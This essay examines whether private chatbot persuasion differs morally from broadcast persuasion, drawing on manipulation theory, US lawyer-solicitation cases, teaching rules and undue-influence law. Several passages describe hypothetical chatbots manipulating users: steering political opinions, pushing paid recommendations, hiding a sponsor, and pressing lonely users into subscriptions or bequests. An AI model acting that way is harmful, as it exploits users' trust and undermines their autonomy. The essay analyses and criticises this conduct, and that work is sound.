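# Whether One-to-One Persuasion by AI Differs Morally from Broadcast Persuasion

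## What separates a conversation from a broadcast

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots, to change what people believe, want or do. Older arguments about the ethics of persuasion focused on two forms. In broadcast persuasion, one message goes out to many people and anyone can inspect it, as with a newspaper editorial or a television advertisement. In one-to-one persuasion, a speaker tries to change one person's mind, and that person can reply. Chatbots hold private conversations of this kind on a scale that only broadcasters used to reach, and philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether that makes their influence morally different from a broadcaster's.

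### One argument, four carriers

Suppose a city is about to vote on a new tram line, and its supporters argue that the tram will take ten minutes off the average commute and cost each household forty dollars a year. They put this argument on a billboard and on a leaflet for every letterbox. A campaign worker makes it on a doorstep, and a chatbot gives it to a resident who has asked about the vote. The facts and the logic are the same each time, so if only the content of an argument mattered morally, all four deliveries would be morally equivalent.

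Yet the situations differ a good deal. The canvasser may learn within a minute that the householder has just lost her driving licence, and can build the rest of the talk on it. The billboard stays as it was. Seven features of the situation can change while the argument does not:

| Feature | Billboard | Leaflet | Canvasser | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | Campaign | Campaign | Campaign | Usually the user |
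| Personalisation | None | By district at most | By what the householder says and shows | By what the user types, plus any stored data |
| Can the listener reply, and can the speaker be moved? | No | No | Yes, sometimes | Yes, within the conversation |
| Rival voice | On the next billboard | In the same letterbox | Seldom on the doorstep | Seldom in the conversation |
| Visibility to outsiders | Full | Full | Slight | Normally none beyond the company |
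| Trust or dependence | Low | Low | Low to moderate | Anything from low to very high |
| Conversations per source | None | None | Dozens a day | Millions a day |

Personalisation here means adapting a message to facts known or inferred about the listener. A rival voice is a source able and willing to present the opposing view to the same listener.

In ordinary life, these features do not always occur together. A charity's letter can open with the reader's name and last donation, but the reader cannot argue with it. A radio phone-in lets listeners reply, but in front of the whole audience. The same chatbot can fit different places in the table, depending on whether it waits for a question about the tram or raises the subject itself. A similar method already exists in the debate about paternalism, which is interference with people for their own good. According to Bet On It's *Escaping Paternalism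 Book Club Part 5*, the book *Escaping Paternalism* sorts interventions by factors such as whether anyone invited them and whether they come from a monopolist or one of several competitors. The book also warns that these factors tend to occur together, and the same caution applies to conversations. People often trust the other party in a private conversation, so an objection to its privacy can easily be an objection to that trust.

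Two rows need more explanation, starting with the one about being moved. A canvasser who hears the same good objection at thirty doors may begin to doubt the tram, or at least tell the campaign office. A chatbot can concede the objection to one resident and then give the original argument to the next, because what a resident says in one conversation does not ordinarily change the model or what it tells anyone else.

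The other difference is the presence of a rival speaker. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person who knows only one side of a case knows little even of that side. A rival also changes what a speaker may fairly do. *Schumpeter's picture of economic and political institutions* observes that a lawyer may fairly use deliberate fallacies on a judge, because everyone in court knows the speech may contain them. The article contrasts this with advertising, which typically pursues its aim implicitly and through emotion. Nobody on a doorstep or in a chat window has the job of pointing out fallacies.

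### A private talk with a broadcaster's reach

A company cannot film a separate advertisement for every customer, so a celebrity in an advertisement addresses all of them at once. Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that a companion chatbot, one designed to act as a friend or romantic partner, can hold a separate, private conversation with each user. It could suggest a restaurant for dinner that pays for the mention, or ask what the user thought of a televised debate and then steer the conversation towards doubts about one candidate. These examples were hypothetical, but Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, already had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. An in-house study that Burtell and Woodside cite found that its conversations averaged 23 turns per session, compared with nine for text messages between humans.

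Scale matters even if each conversation has almost no effect. Suppose a million residents each discuss the tram with someone, and each conversation shifts the chance of a yes vote by a tenth of a percentage point. If each resident talks to a different friend, and the friends' leanings are as random as coin tosses, the effects mostly cancel and the typical net effect is about one vote (the square root of a million, times 0.001). If one model does all the talking and its disposition (its stable tendency to answer, emphasise or recommend in a certain way) favours the tram, the effects add up to a thousand votes. Real friends' leanings are less independent than coin tosses, so the actual difference is smaller. A newspaper with a million readers and a steady slant would produce the same thousand votes, but critics can read the newspaper, while nobody outside the company can read the million conversations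 side by side.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Showing that any of this is wrong requires an account of which kinds of influence are objectionable. Persuasion in the broad sense covers nearly any way of changing someone's mind, while rational persuasion does so by offering reasons that the person can reflect on and evaluate. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, explain related terms with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work later in summer. She can argue that customers stay out longer on light evenings, so late shifts would bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. In both cases she appeals openly to their judgement and leaves the decision with them. If she threatens to fire them, she coerces them by removing every acceptable option but one. The staff still make the decision themselves, even if they resent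 it, and could explain afterwards why they gave in.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that the target does not notice and could not easily come to notice. On their account, it interferes with the target's decision-making. In one of their examples, friends know that a man who loves martinis also worries about his weight. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink that evening. The articles may be accurate and the decision may be good even by his own standards, but the friends have still manipulated him because they influenced his decision through a plan he knew nothing about. The posts were a broadcast to everyone else, but they were manipulative because the friends secretly aimed them at him. The outward form of a message, such as a billboard or a chatbot conversation, therefore does not determine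 what kind of influence it is.

A well-known problem for the hidden-influence view is that some manipulation happens in the open. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle notes that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are familiar forms of manipulation, and that their targets usually see what is happening. He sorts the rival theories into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. He himself proposes that a manipulator induces a mistake, either a faulty belief, desire or emotion or a weak-willed choice. No definition is generally accepted, but a workable one that covers both secret plans and guilt trips is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, often by concealment.

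The encyclopedia entry opens with ten tactics that a man might use on a woman who has resisted his reasons. A broadcaster could use several of them on a billboard, such as exaggerating, arousing fear, or suggesting that one's friends will disapprove. But a broadcaster can't use a billboard to sulk, threaten to end a friendship, or wear down one particular woman's confidence in her own judgement until she relies on the speaker's. These tactics need an exchange, and most of them need a relationship. Conversation therefore allows forms of manipulation that a broadcaster can scarcely use, which is a stronger point than saying that it makes the old forms work better.

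It is also unclear whether a chatbot can manipulate anyone, since manipulation seems to require a manipulator with a purpose. Burtell and Woodside cite Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, although Google had no wish to persuade him of it. Some philosophers keep the requirement of intent and speak only of "manipulation-like" influence by machines. Others loosen or drop it. On one proposal, influence is manipulative if whoever exerts it disregards whether it gives the target good reasons. On a related view, a designer who takes too little care can make a system manipulative without meaning to. The looser accounts seem more useful here because they make it possible to assess the developer's care without settling what, if anything, goes on inside the model.

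Jürgen Habermas, the German social theorist, drew a different distinction in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding. Each makes claims that the other may challenge, and each is prepared to give reasons or give way. In strategic action, a speaker treats the other person's response as something to bring about. Strategic action can be open, as in bargaining or advertising, or concealed, when the speaker lets the listener believe that they are working the question out together. A chatbot that asks what the resident thinks and answers her worry about the cost appears to be engaged in communicative action. If its operator has set it to win votes for the tram, that appearance misleads her. Disclosing the aim would remove much of this objection, but no argument of hers could change what the operator wants, and that problem would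 remain.

### Reasons that intrude

Susser and colleagues argue that the harm of manipulation is the loss of autonomy, a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices through their own reasoning. "Autonomy is not the absence of influence, but the presence of self-government," they write, and even an autonomous person is only partly the author of their life. The philosopher Sarah Buss has objected that manipulated people normally still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since courtship could hardly happen without it. Her objection is a reason for caution in concluding that someone was wronged because they were influenced, but it does less to excuse influence that a person would reject on learning how it worked.

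In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), the philosopher George Tsai argued that giving someone even honest reasons can be paternalistic when three conditions hold together: the speaker acts out of concern mixed with distrust of the listener's ability to weigh the matter, the speaker conveys that distrust, and the advice takes away a chance for the listener to think it through alone. For example, a husband who lists every consideration for and against his wife's job offer before she has had an evening to think about it may insult her even if everything he says is true.

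A billboard can hardly offend in this way, because it expresses no view of any particular passer-by. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) similarly argues that a state's general laws have a moral advantage over paternalism between individuals, partly because they discriminate less among the people they govern. If that is right, personalisation has a moral drawback even when it adds no persuasive power. The argument applies only partly to chatbots. A program may have no distrust to convey, though its designers may, and a user who has asked for the reasons can hardly complain about receiving them.

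Invitation also matters in the replies to Tsai. Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, accepts that offering reasons can be disrespectful but says the wrong lies in acting against the listener's will. That would make an uninvited political pitch worse than the same words in answer to a question. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, starts instead from the premise that offering people reasons on a moral matter is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. If so, a chatbot that refused to discuss the tram for fear of swaying anyone would withhold a form of respect.

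Conversations also change character as they go on. Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, drew on about 200 filmed consultations at a Norwegian hospital, ten of which involved a reluctant patient. In one, a man facing a kidney stone operation wanted to be fully anaesthetised because he dreaded the needle for a spinal block. The doctor recommended the block, argued for it, asked about his fears, and argued again. When he asked once more about full anaesthesia, she replied that it was frightening too, since it would stop his breathing, and he hesitantly agreed to the block. In Fleisje's reading, the doctor began with advice, moved on to an honest attempt to change his mind, and ended by overriding a preference he still held. No single sentence marks the change. Persuasion by leaflet ends after one attempt, whereas a speaker can keep pressing someone who has said no, and a chatbot can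 do so without tiring.

### Who has to justify their influence

A practical dispute about legitimacy underlies these distinctions. Power is legitimate when it is rightly held and exercised, so that those under it have reason to accept it. People expect legitimacy of governments and courts, but seldom expect as much of a publisher, a teacher or an advertiser. The law may punish a libel or a false claim about a product, but an editor need not first establish a right to influence readers. The reasons for this leniency draw on the features in the table. A reader who dislikes one newspaper can buy another, and a critic can quote the editorial and answer it in print. Parents can look at the textbook, and shoppers know that the advertiser wants a sale.

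An AI developer can argue that it should be treated like an editor, since training a model to emphasise some things over others is what editors have always done. How far this argument succeeds depends on which of three positions is correct.

On the first view, one-to-one persuasion by AI differs in kind from broadcasting. Some feature of the exchange creates a duty that a broadcaster does not have, however much influence it has, so comparing the developer to an editor does little to defend the developer. The duty might come from the apparent openness to correction that Habermas's distinction brings out, the judgement about a particular person that troubled Tsai, or the absence of anyone to answer back. American law offers a loose precedent, since the Supreme Court has let states restrict a lawyer's private pitch to an accident victim more tightly than an advertisement. Defenders of this view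 have to find a wrong that remains when the effects are equal, so that a chatbot that moves ten voters does something objectionable that a billboard moving ten voters does not.

The second position is that one-to-one persuasion by AI differs from broadcasting only in degree. Newspapers cultivate loyal readers and advertisers choose their audiences, so each worrying feature already exists in broadcasting in a weaker form. On this view, developers owe more of what publishers owe, such as accuracy and openness about who is paying, in proportion to their reach and their users' trust. The view has difficulty accounting for the combination of wide reach and privacy. A broadcaster reaches many people but is ordinarily exposed to public scrutiny, while a private adviser avoids that scrutiny but reaches few people. A chatbot may have no wider reach than a broadcaster and no more privacy than an adviser,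 and still escape both limits.

According to the third position, no difference between one-to-one and broadcast persuasion matters morally, and ordinary rules against fraud and deception are enough. The long dispute over advertising supports this view. Vance Packard accused the industry of exploiting people's hidden weaknesses in 1957, well before conversational advertising existed. Broadcasts by well-meaning institutions can be suspect too. In *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, Brown suggests that persuasive health messages seem harmless partly because philosophers' definitions of persuasion exclude much of what people ordinarily call persuasion.

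Felix Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) adds a practical reason for calm. In experiments, a conversation with a chatbot changes opinions more than a static message, a fixed text that the reader cannot answer, but outside the laboratory the hard part is getting anyone's attention. This is a reason to doubt predictions of large effects on elections. It is a weaker answer to a charge of wrongdoing, because trying to manipulate someone can be wrong even if the attempt fails. Getting attention is also harder for a campaign's chatbot, which has to find residents willing to talk about trams, than for an assistant they already consult every day.

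## Lawyers who solicit accident victims in person

American rules are stricter for lawyers who solicit clients in person than for those who advertise, even though an advertisement can make the same offer. This makes them a practical test of whether the form of an exchange justifies treating it differently. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978).

In February 1974 Albert Ohralik, a lawyer in Montville, Ohio, heard at the post office about a car accident that had happened eleven days earlier. An uninsured driver had hit a car driven by Carol McClintock, whom Ohralik knew slightly, injuring her and her passenger, Wanda Lou Holbert, both 18. Ohralik telephoned McClintock's parents, visited them, and then went to the hospital, where he found McClintock in traction and asked her to sign an agreement letting him represent her. She wanted to talk to her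 parents first. He went back to them with a tape recorder hidden under his raincoat and found that their insurance policy would pay up to $12,500 to each of the young women. McClintock told her parents by telephone that he could go ahead, and two days later she signed a contract giving him a third of any money she recovered.

He had meanwhile got Holbert's name and address from the McClintocks by saying he wanted to ask her about the accident. He arrived at her home uninvited on the day she left hospital and secretly recorded most of the conversation. He asked briefly about the crash, then offered her a "little tip" about the insurance policy. She said she did not really understand what was going on. He offered to represent her for a third of the proceeds and told her to say "O.K." if she agreed, which she did. When her mother tried to cancel the agreement the next day, he insisted it was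 binding. Both women eventually dismissed him. He sued McClintock for breach of contract and settled for $4,166.66, and he demanded $2,466.66 from Holbert to give up his claim on her insurance money. Ohio's supreme court suspended him indefinitely.

Ohralik's defence relied on the previous year's decision in *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court protected two Phoenix lawyers who had advertised their prices for uncontested divorces, name changes and other routine work in a daily newspaper. Ohralik argued that his visits had done the same thing as their advertisement, since he told two people about their rights and about a lawyer willing to help. He had a fair case on content, since even Justice Thurgood Marshall, who agreed that Ohio could punish him, noted that his advice about the policy was apparently correct. But *Bates* had expressly left open what states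 could do about lawyers who approach clients in the hospital room or at the accident site, and in *Ohralik* the Court upheld Ohio's punishment without a dissent.

### Four reasons and a footnote

The majority first argued that a reader can act on an advertisement or ignore it, whereas a lawyer in the room may press for an answer before the listener has had time to compare fees or think the matter over. Holbert gave her answer within one conversation, and when her mother had second thoughts a day later, Ohralik said it was too late.

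The U.S. Supreme Court's next reason was that nobody else was there to offer another view. American free-speech doctrine relies heavily on counter-speech, and the Court quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's maxim from 1927 that "the fitting remedy for evil counsels is good ones". But it said a private pitch may leave no opportunity for any remedy, because neither the bar, nor a supervising authority, nor the client's family can step in. For counter-speech to work, someone able to answer the lawyer must know what he said and must reach the listener before she acts on it. The Court did not separate these two conditions. Ohralik's visit to Holbert met neither of them, whereas a newspaper advertisement normally meets both.

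The Court also said that a lawyer is "a professional trained in the art of persuasion", and that an injured or distressed person may trust him regardless of his qualifications or her need for a lawyer. It reasoned that her situation makes her easier to influence and the approach more intrusive, so an uninvited lawyer can wrong her by turning up, even if no other harm follows.

Finally, outsiders cannot see what happens. Often the only witnesses are the lawyer and the person he wants as a client, who may be too distressed to remember the details. Even Ohralik's tape did not settle what was said. Holbert testified that it left out his opening remarks, in which he introduced himself as a lawyer, and Ohralik conceded that he had started recording only once he was sitting in her living room. This difficulty of proof explains the most severe part of the ruling. Ohio did not have to show that Ohralik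 had deceived or harmed anyone, and could punish the approach itself as a preventive measure, because abuse was likely in those circumstances and hard to detect.

The Court accepted in a footnote that people who walk into a law office for the first time are just as ignorant of the law as Holbert was, but it thought that a client who seeks out a lawyer has already made several decisions. She has picked the lawyer, at least for a consultation, and the moment. She has had a chance to talk to family, friends or a referral agency, and she has chosen whether to come alone. The person whom a lawyer approaches has done none of this. This makes the moral importance of an invitation fairly concrete, because each of these decisions gives the client some protection against one of the dangers the Court had listed.

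### Where the restriction ends

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for another lawyer, in *In re Primus*, on the same day it ruled against Ohralik. Edna Smith Primus worked without pay for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a non-profit that goes to court over constitutional rights. In 1973 she spoke to women in Aiken County, South Carolina, where newspapers had reported that mothers were being made to accept sterilisation to keep their public medical assistance. She later wrote to one of the women, Mary Etta Williams, that the ACLU would like to sue the doctor on her behalf. South Carolina reprimanded Primus for the letter, and the Court reversed the reprimand. It said that a state need only show potential danger to punish in-person commercial solicitation, but must prove actual misconduct to punish political expression.

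It is hard to isolate the effect of using a letter by comparing the two cases, because Primus also differed from Ohralik in motive, and the Court gave weight to both differences. The facts of *Primus* also include a second private encounter, which was not part of the charge. Soon after the letter came, Williams took her sick child to the same doctor and met the doctor's lawyer there. She signed a release of liability at the lawyer's request and telephoned Primus from the doctor's office to say she would not sue.

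Later cases separated the two differences. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), a lawyer seeking paying clients had advertised in 36 newspapers to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement brought in more than 200 inquiries and 106 lawsuits. The Court protected it, reasoning that print lacks the force of an advocate's presence and leaves the reader time to reflect. But the Court upheld the part of the reprimand that faulted the lawyer for promising "no legal fees" without mentioning that losing clients might owe court costs. In her partial dissent, Justice O'Connor (1985) thought the Court had drawn too sharp a contrast between print and a personal visit. She argued that a reader who wants to know whether the printed advice applies to her has to consult the lawyer who placed the advertisement,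 and then faces all the risks of a private pitch.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered more individually targeted solicitation in *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988). A Kentucky lawyer wanted to write to people whose homes were in foreclosure, telling each of them that he had heard about it. The state argued that such people are overwhelmed and easily led. The majority answered that they would be just as overwhelmed when reading a newspaper, so the question was whether the means of communication helped a lawyer exploit their condition. It held that a letter does not, because the reader can put it in a drawer. It also held that a state could not ban a letter for efficiently reaching only the people it would interest. The majority did see a risk in personalising a letter's contents, since this may lead the reader to overestimate how well the lawyer knows her case. It proposed that lawyers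 file such letters with a state agency. O'Connor, dissenting again, added that other lawyers rarely see personalised letters, so the writers are less restrained by concern for their reputations.

*Shapero* did not settle how much the listener's vulnerability matters, however. According to *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association (1978)*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, the Court in 1995 upheld a Florida rule that barred personal-injury lawyers from writing to victims or their families within 30 days of an accident or disaster. A letter is as easy to set aside on the second day as on the fortieth, so the recipient's condition must sometimes matter even without the pressure of a face-to-face meeting.

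The U.S. Supreme Court's *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) is the most instructive limit here because it protected live, uninvited, commercial conversation. Scott Fane, an accountant, found clients by telephoning business executives and arranging to meet them, which Florida prohibited. Eight of the nine justices sided with Fane. They valued personal exchange because it lets a buyer assess the seller, ask questions and compare alternatives in detail. Fane's prospects were experienced, met him in their own offices at a time they chose, and usually had an accountant already, which gave them an independent basis for judging what he said. The Court also faulted Florida for offering neither studies nor anecdotes showing that such calls did harm. Justice O'Connor dissented, arguing that a lawyer's power over clients comes from expertise as well as training in advocacy, and that an accountant's expertise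 can overawe people too.

### The same reasons applied to a chatbot

A chatbot that argues for the tram while answering a resident's question about the vote puts little pressure on her to decide immediately. She can close the window, ask her sister, and return in a week or not at all. She also signs nothing, so she can change her mind without owing anyone money, whereas McClintock was sued after changing hers. In this respect the conversation is more like a letter she can put in a drawer than a lawyer's visit. But a designer can restore the pressure with an offer that expires at midnight, or with reminders that continue after the resident has asked for them to stop, much as Ohralik carried on after Mrs Holbert's request.

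The argument about counter-speech applies only in part. One of its two conditions holds, because there is usually time for someone to reach the resident before she votes. The other often fails, because the tram's opponents cannot rebut an argument that the chatbot built around her circumstances and that perhaps nobody else received. They can still publish a general case against the tram, and *Edenfield* suggests that an informed source outside the conversation may be enough protection. Fane's clients had such a source in their existing accountants. Whether chatbot users hear from such sources is a separate empirical question.

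The Court distinguished lawyers from accountants partly because legal training emphasises advocacy and accounting training emphasises independence. A developer can train a model towards either, so whether this reason applies to a chatbot depends on how the company built it. O'Connor's view of expertise could apply however the system was trained, because a system that answers questions on law, medicine and transport policy with the same fluency may carry authority with people who cannot check its answers. The *Ohralik* rule suits patients in traction and the *Edenfield* rule suits executives, but the same chatbot talks to both, often without any indication of which is which. Florida's 30-day rule suggests a workable answer, to hold back commercial or political pitches when the user has just described a bereavement, an injury or an eviction.

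The Court treated two visibility problems as one. The first is proving what the speaker said. A chatbot user is much better off than Holbert here if the service keeps the conversation, because she has a full transcript, whereas Holbert had a disputed tape in her opponent's possession. The second is that no outsider routinely reviews what was said, and a transcript that stays in one person's account does little to change that. Kentucky could ask a lawyer to file his letter because the letter was a fixed text. A chatbot composes its text as it goes, so a regulator would have to ask for something else, such as the operator's instructions or a sample of conversations.

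The strongest point in the chatbot's favour is that the user normally starts the exchange. She makes all the decisions listed in the Court's footnote, including which adviser to consult and when, so the complaint of intrusion does not apply. But her invitation covers only what she asked about, and a request for a recipe does not invite a view on trams. Ohralik's conduct shows how a speaker can stretch an invitation. Mrs McClintock had agreed to his hospital visit, where he then asked her daughter for a signature. He reached Holbert on the pretext of asking about the crash.

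Being sought out also creates duties. A lawyer owes his client loyalty and must fully disclose anything he does that affects her interests, which is why Marshall thought the hidden recorder so damning. A person who consults a chatbot has similar grounds to expect that the answer serves her. If a sponsor has secretly paid for the tram argument, the secrecy is worse because she asked for the answer and relied on it in a way that a passer-by does not rely on a billboard.

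### What a solicitation rule proves about morality

These cases concern what a state may forbid, which does not directly settle what is morally wrong. A preventive rule prohibits some harmless conduct by design. Marshall described a "benign" solicitation, truthful and unpressured, to a client able to decide, and doubted that a state could ban it. He also pointed out that the profession's rules began as etiquette and that they keep information from people outside the social circles where everyone knows a lawyer. Some scholars, he noted, suspect the bar of using the rules to shut out recent immigrants. A long-standing restriction may therefore reflect the interests of those who wrote it as much as the wrong it prevents.

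The rules also leave out conduct that looks just as bad. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that insurance adjusters who press injured people to sign away their claims pose many of the same dangers, yet mostly fall outside the bar's control. The doctor's lawyer who got a release from Williams did not have to defend himself in *Primus* either. The rules target licensed lawyers who solicit business, even though someone who feels cornered by an adjuster has just as much reason to complain.

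The stronger protection for political speech also does not show that political manipulation matters less than commercial manipulation. In *Primus*, the Court worried that broad rules would let officials punish unpopular causes at their discretion. That is a reason to distrust the state to regulate speech, and it would apply fully to a law governing what chatbots may say about a tram. It does not change a developer's own obligations, because a company can refuse to sell hidden political persuasion without giving officials any power over speech.

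The cases offer evidence about which features of persuasion matter. The same true information about an insurance policy was punishable in a bedside pitch but would probably have been protected in a newspaper, so legal treatment depends on more than content. *Edenfield* is strong evidence that conversation itself is not the problem, since Fane's calls were protected even though they were personal, interactive, uninvited and private. His case differed from Ohralik's in the listener's state of mind, time to reflect and access to another opinion. This better fits the view that one-to-one persuasion needs more justification as listeners lose these protections than the view that it differs in kind from broadcast persuasion.

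*Ohralik* is also a problem for the view that ordinary rules against fraud are enough. Ohio had such rules, but the Court allowed it to go beyond them because a rule against deception does little when the only witnesses are the deceiver and the deceived. Ohio did so without silencing lawyers. A lawyer could still give Holbert unsolicited advice about her rights, but he could not accept her as a paying client as a result. The same approach to chatbots would let a system discuss insurers, restaurants or candidates with anyone, but bar its operator from taking money for the choice that follows.

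## Teachers and clergy

Teachers and clergy have far more influence over the people in their care than Ohralik had over the two women he signed up as clients. Pupils see the same teacher for a year or more, at an age when they can check little of what they hear. Believers tell a priest things they would tell nobody else. Both professions openly try to shape people's values, and few people think that wrong in itself. So either intimate influence needs no special justification, or these two roles provide one. The best evidence for deciding between these explanations comes from disputes about when a teacher or priest has gone too far.

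### When teaching becomes indoctrination

The usual charge against teachers is indoctrination. Ranalli notes in *Indoctrination* (2022) that people make this charge against schools that coerce pupils into religious belief, leave out widely accepted science, or promote controversial moral and political views. Philosophers have tried to define indoctrination by what the teacher teaches, by methods such as drill or fear, and by an intention to make a belief unshakeable. None of these works well alone. Children learn their times tables by drill, and a sincere believer may indoctrinate a class while meaning only to tell it the truth. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, in their chapter *Indoctrination* (2009), looked instead at the effect on the pupil. They argue that indoctrination produces closed-mindedness, which means the pupil is so attached to a belief, even a true one, that she cannot or will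 not weigh contrary reasons fairly.

Teachers cannot avoid influencing pupils by holding back. Blog of the APA's *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026) points out that bare classroom walls also shape pupils, though differently from a poster saying that all are welcome. Children also learn to deliberate open-mindedly through teaching, so nobody can wait until they have that ability before influencing them. People accept a teacher's influence largely because it gives children the means to judge it later. This justification weakens as pupils grow up. Most adults who consult a chatbot can already deliberate, so a developer that wants to form their values cannot appeal to their immaturity. The developer of a tutoring program for eight-year-olds could, but would also take on a teacher's duties.

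Michael Hand, a philosopher of education at the University of Birmingham, has given the most discussed answer to the question of which issues a teacher may settle for the class. He distinguishes directive teaching, which guides pupils towards an approved answer, from nondirective teaching, which sets out the possible answers as impartially as possible. Education University of Hong Kong's *Is there a principled exception to the epistemic criterion of controversiality?* (2025) summarises his "epistemic criterion", under which a teacher should be nondirective if and only if people can hold contrary views without being unreasonable. Disagreement alone does not make a question open, so a teacher need not be nondirective about the shape of the earth just because some people believe it is flat. In the tram vote, a teacher could say outright whether the ten-minute saving fits the timetable, but should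 leave open whether the saving is worth forty dollars a year.

In *When to Teach for Belief*, Tillson (2017) kept the criterion for "momentous propositions" but rejected two of Hand's main arguments for it. Some liberals would keep public school teaching within limits that politically reasonable citizens can accept, a restriction that Tillson (2023) opposed in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*. Almost the same dispute arises for chatbots, because somebody has to decide which questions a model treats as settled. Parents can at least argue with a school's decision at a parents' evening, but a user who gets a confident answer about the tram may not know that anyone made such a decision.

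English law is blunter. According to the MP Julian Lewis, peers led by Baroness Cox amended an education bill in May 1986 to make schools handle politically contentious material in a balanced way. The duty is now in the Education Act 1996. Section 406 requires schools to forbid the promotion of partisan political views in teaching any subject. Section 407 requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that pupils get a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come to their attention. Teachers may still give their own opinions, but official professional standards bar them from doing so in ways that exploit pupils' vulnerability.

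Section 407 makes schools present rival views themselves, because pupils have to be in the room and nobody from the other party is there to answer the teacher. Conversations with chatbots also lack an opponent. A partisan teacher can present the other side feebly, so the rule protects pupils less than a real opponent would. It is also hard to enforce. In *Getting politics out of the classroom*, O'Brien complains that schools break the rule without consequence. One of his examples is a social media post by a school in Coventry, which he could criticise only because the school had published it.

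The same schools have more freedom with religion. Lichten (2018), in *Religion and politics*, objects that a political party could not run a school even if it paid all the costs, whereas the law lets religious bodies promote their beliefs in the schools they run. He has a point, since a religion can shape a child's values at least as deeply as a party can. The best defence of the difference is that faith schools declare their faith, so parents know what they are choosing, and English law lets them withdraw a child from worship and religious education. Neither safeguard works if the school, or the chatbot, has an undisclosed slant.

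### A gift to a sisterhood

A different legal question was what clergy could use their influence on adults to obtain. Miss Allcard, a wealthy merchant's daughter, joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1871 and gave most of her fortune to its superior, Miss Skinner. The sisters promised poverty and obedience, and a rule forbade them to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. Allcard left in 1879 and later sued for some of the money. After she lost at trial, The Spectator reported in February 1887 that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer.

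In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), the Court of Appeal took a different view of the gifts. The judges did not find that Skinner had deceived or bullied Allcard, but they held that Allcard had made the gifts under undue influence, which in English law means influence strong enough that a court will not treat a gift as freely given. The gifts might have stood if she had received independent advice, but the sisterhood's rules kept her from getting it. Allcard still lost, by two votes to one, because she had waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood to sue.

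The doctrine of undue influence is unusual in not requiring misconduct. In 2002 Sir Martin Nourse, noting "continuing misconceptions" about it, quoted the Allcard court's explanation that courts intervene to prevent people from abusing relationships of trust, not because the recipient has done wrong. Where the relationship and the size of the gift call for an explanation, the recipient has to show that the giver decided freely. In Allcard, the court looked only at what Skinner had gained from someone who obeyed her and did not tell her to stop teaching obedience.

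The Allcard approach gives a fairly precise rule for some uses of chatbots. Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion chatbot every night for a year and then, at its suggestion, buys the company's most expensive subscription or leaves the company money in his will. Anyone challenging the purchase or bequest would not have to find a lie in the transcripts. The company would have to show that he had made up his own mind, preferably after talking to someone with no stake in the result. The approach is less useful when the persuader obtains a belief or a vote, because a court cannot order its return.

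### When clergy tell people how to vote

Courts have tried to protect votes from religious pressure, most often in nineteenth-century Ireland. In an 1870 case from County Longford, Mr Justice Fitzgerald said that a priest could advise and entreat voters, explain why one candidate was better, and "throw the whole weight of his character into the scale". But the priest could not threaten to withhold the sacraments or call a vote for a particular candidate a sin. In 1892 the Bishop of Meath had a letter read from the altars of his diocese and published in local newspapers. It said that no well-informed man could remain a Catholic while clinging to the politics of the late nationalist leader Charles Stewart Parnell. The courts overturned two elections because of the letter.

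An English judge, Richard Mawrey, revived this law in *Erlam & Ors v Rahman & Anor* (2015), a High Court case in which four voters challenged the re-election of Lutfur Rahman as mayor of Tower Hamlets in east London. Six days before the vote in May 2014, the *Weekly Desh*, a newspaper with a circulation of about 20,000, had printed a letter, only in Bengali, signed by 101 imams and other religious leaders. Law & Religion UK's *"Spiritual influence" and elections updated* (2015) reproduces a translation, in which the signatories say that everyone is free to choose a candidate, complain that politicians and the media have insulted Muslims, and declare their "unlimited support" for Rahman. Mawrey concluded from the letter and other evidence that the imams had told Muslims it was their religious duty to vote for Rahman, and he found that this was undue spiritual influence. He also found fraudulent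 postal voting and people voting in other people's names, so the letter was not the only reason Rahman was removed.

The letter was a broadcast, targeted only by the choice of language and newspaper. If it wronged its readers, it did so by drawing on their trust in the men who signed it, which had built up elsewhere, in mosques and conversations. A chatbot might do something similar if it helped someone through a divorce for six months and then added one sentence about the tram, identical for every user.

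Whether the letter wronged its readers is much less clear. It threatened nobody with damnation, and Fitzgerald had expressly allowed a priest to "point out the true line of moral duty". Mawrey's rule forbids clergy to use their office to convince believers that they have a religious duty to vote for someone, which seems stricter than the precedent he relied on. He also held that a court must consider the audience, and treat a community that is "traditional, respectful of authority" differently from a highly educated one. UK Human Rights Blog's *Spiritual Injury voids Mayor's Election* (2015) observed that he distinguished the imams from Anglican bishops, who had also intervened in recent elections, largely on the ground that nobody took the bishops seriously. Under that test, clergy lose some freedom to speak because people believe them. The test also implies that devout voters have poorer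 judgement than others, which is the kind of insult that Tsai found in unwanted advice.

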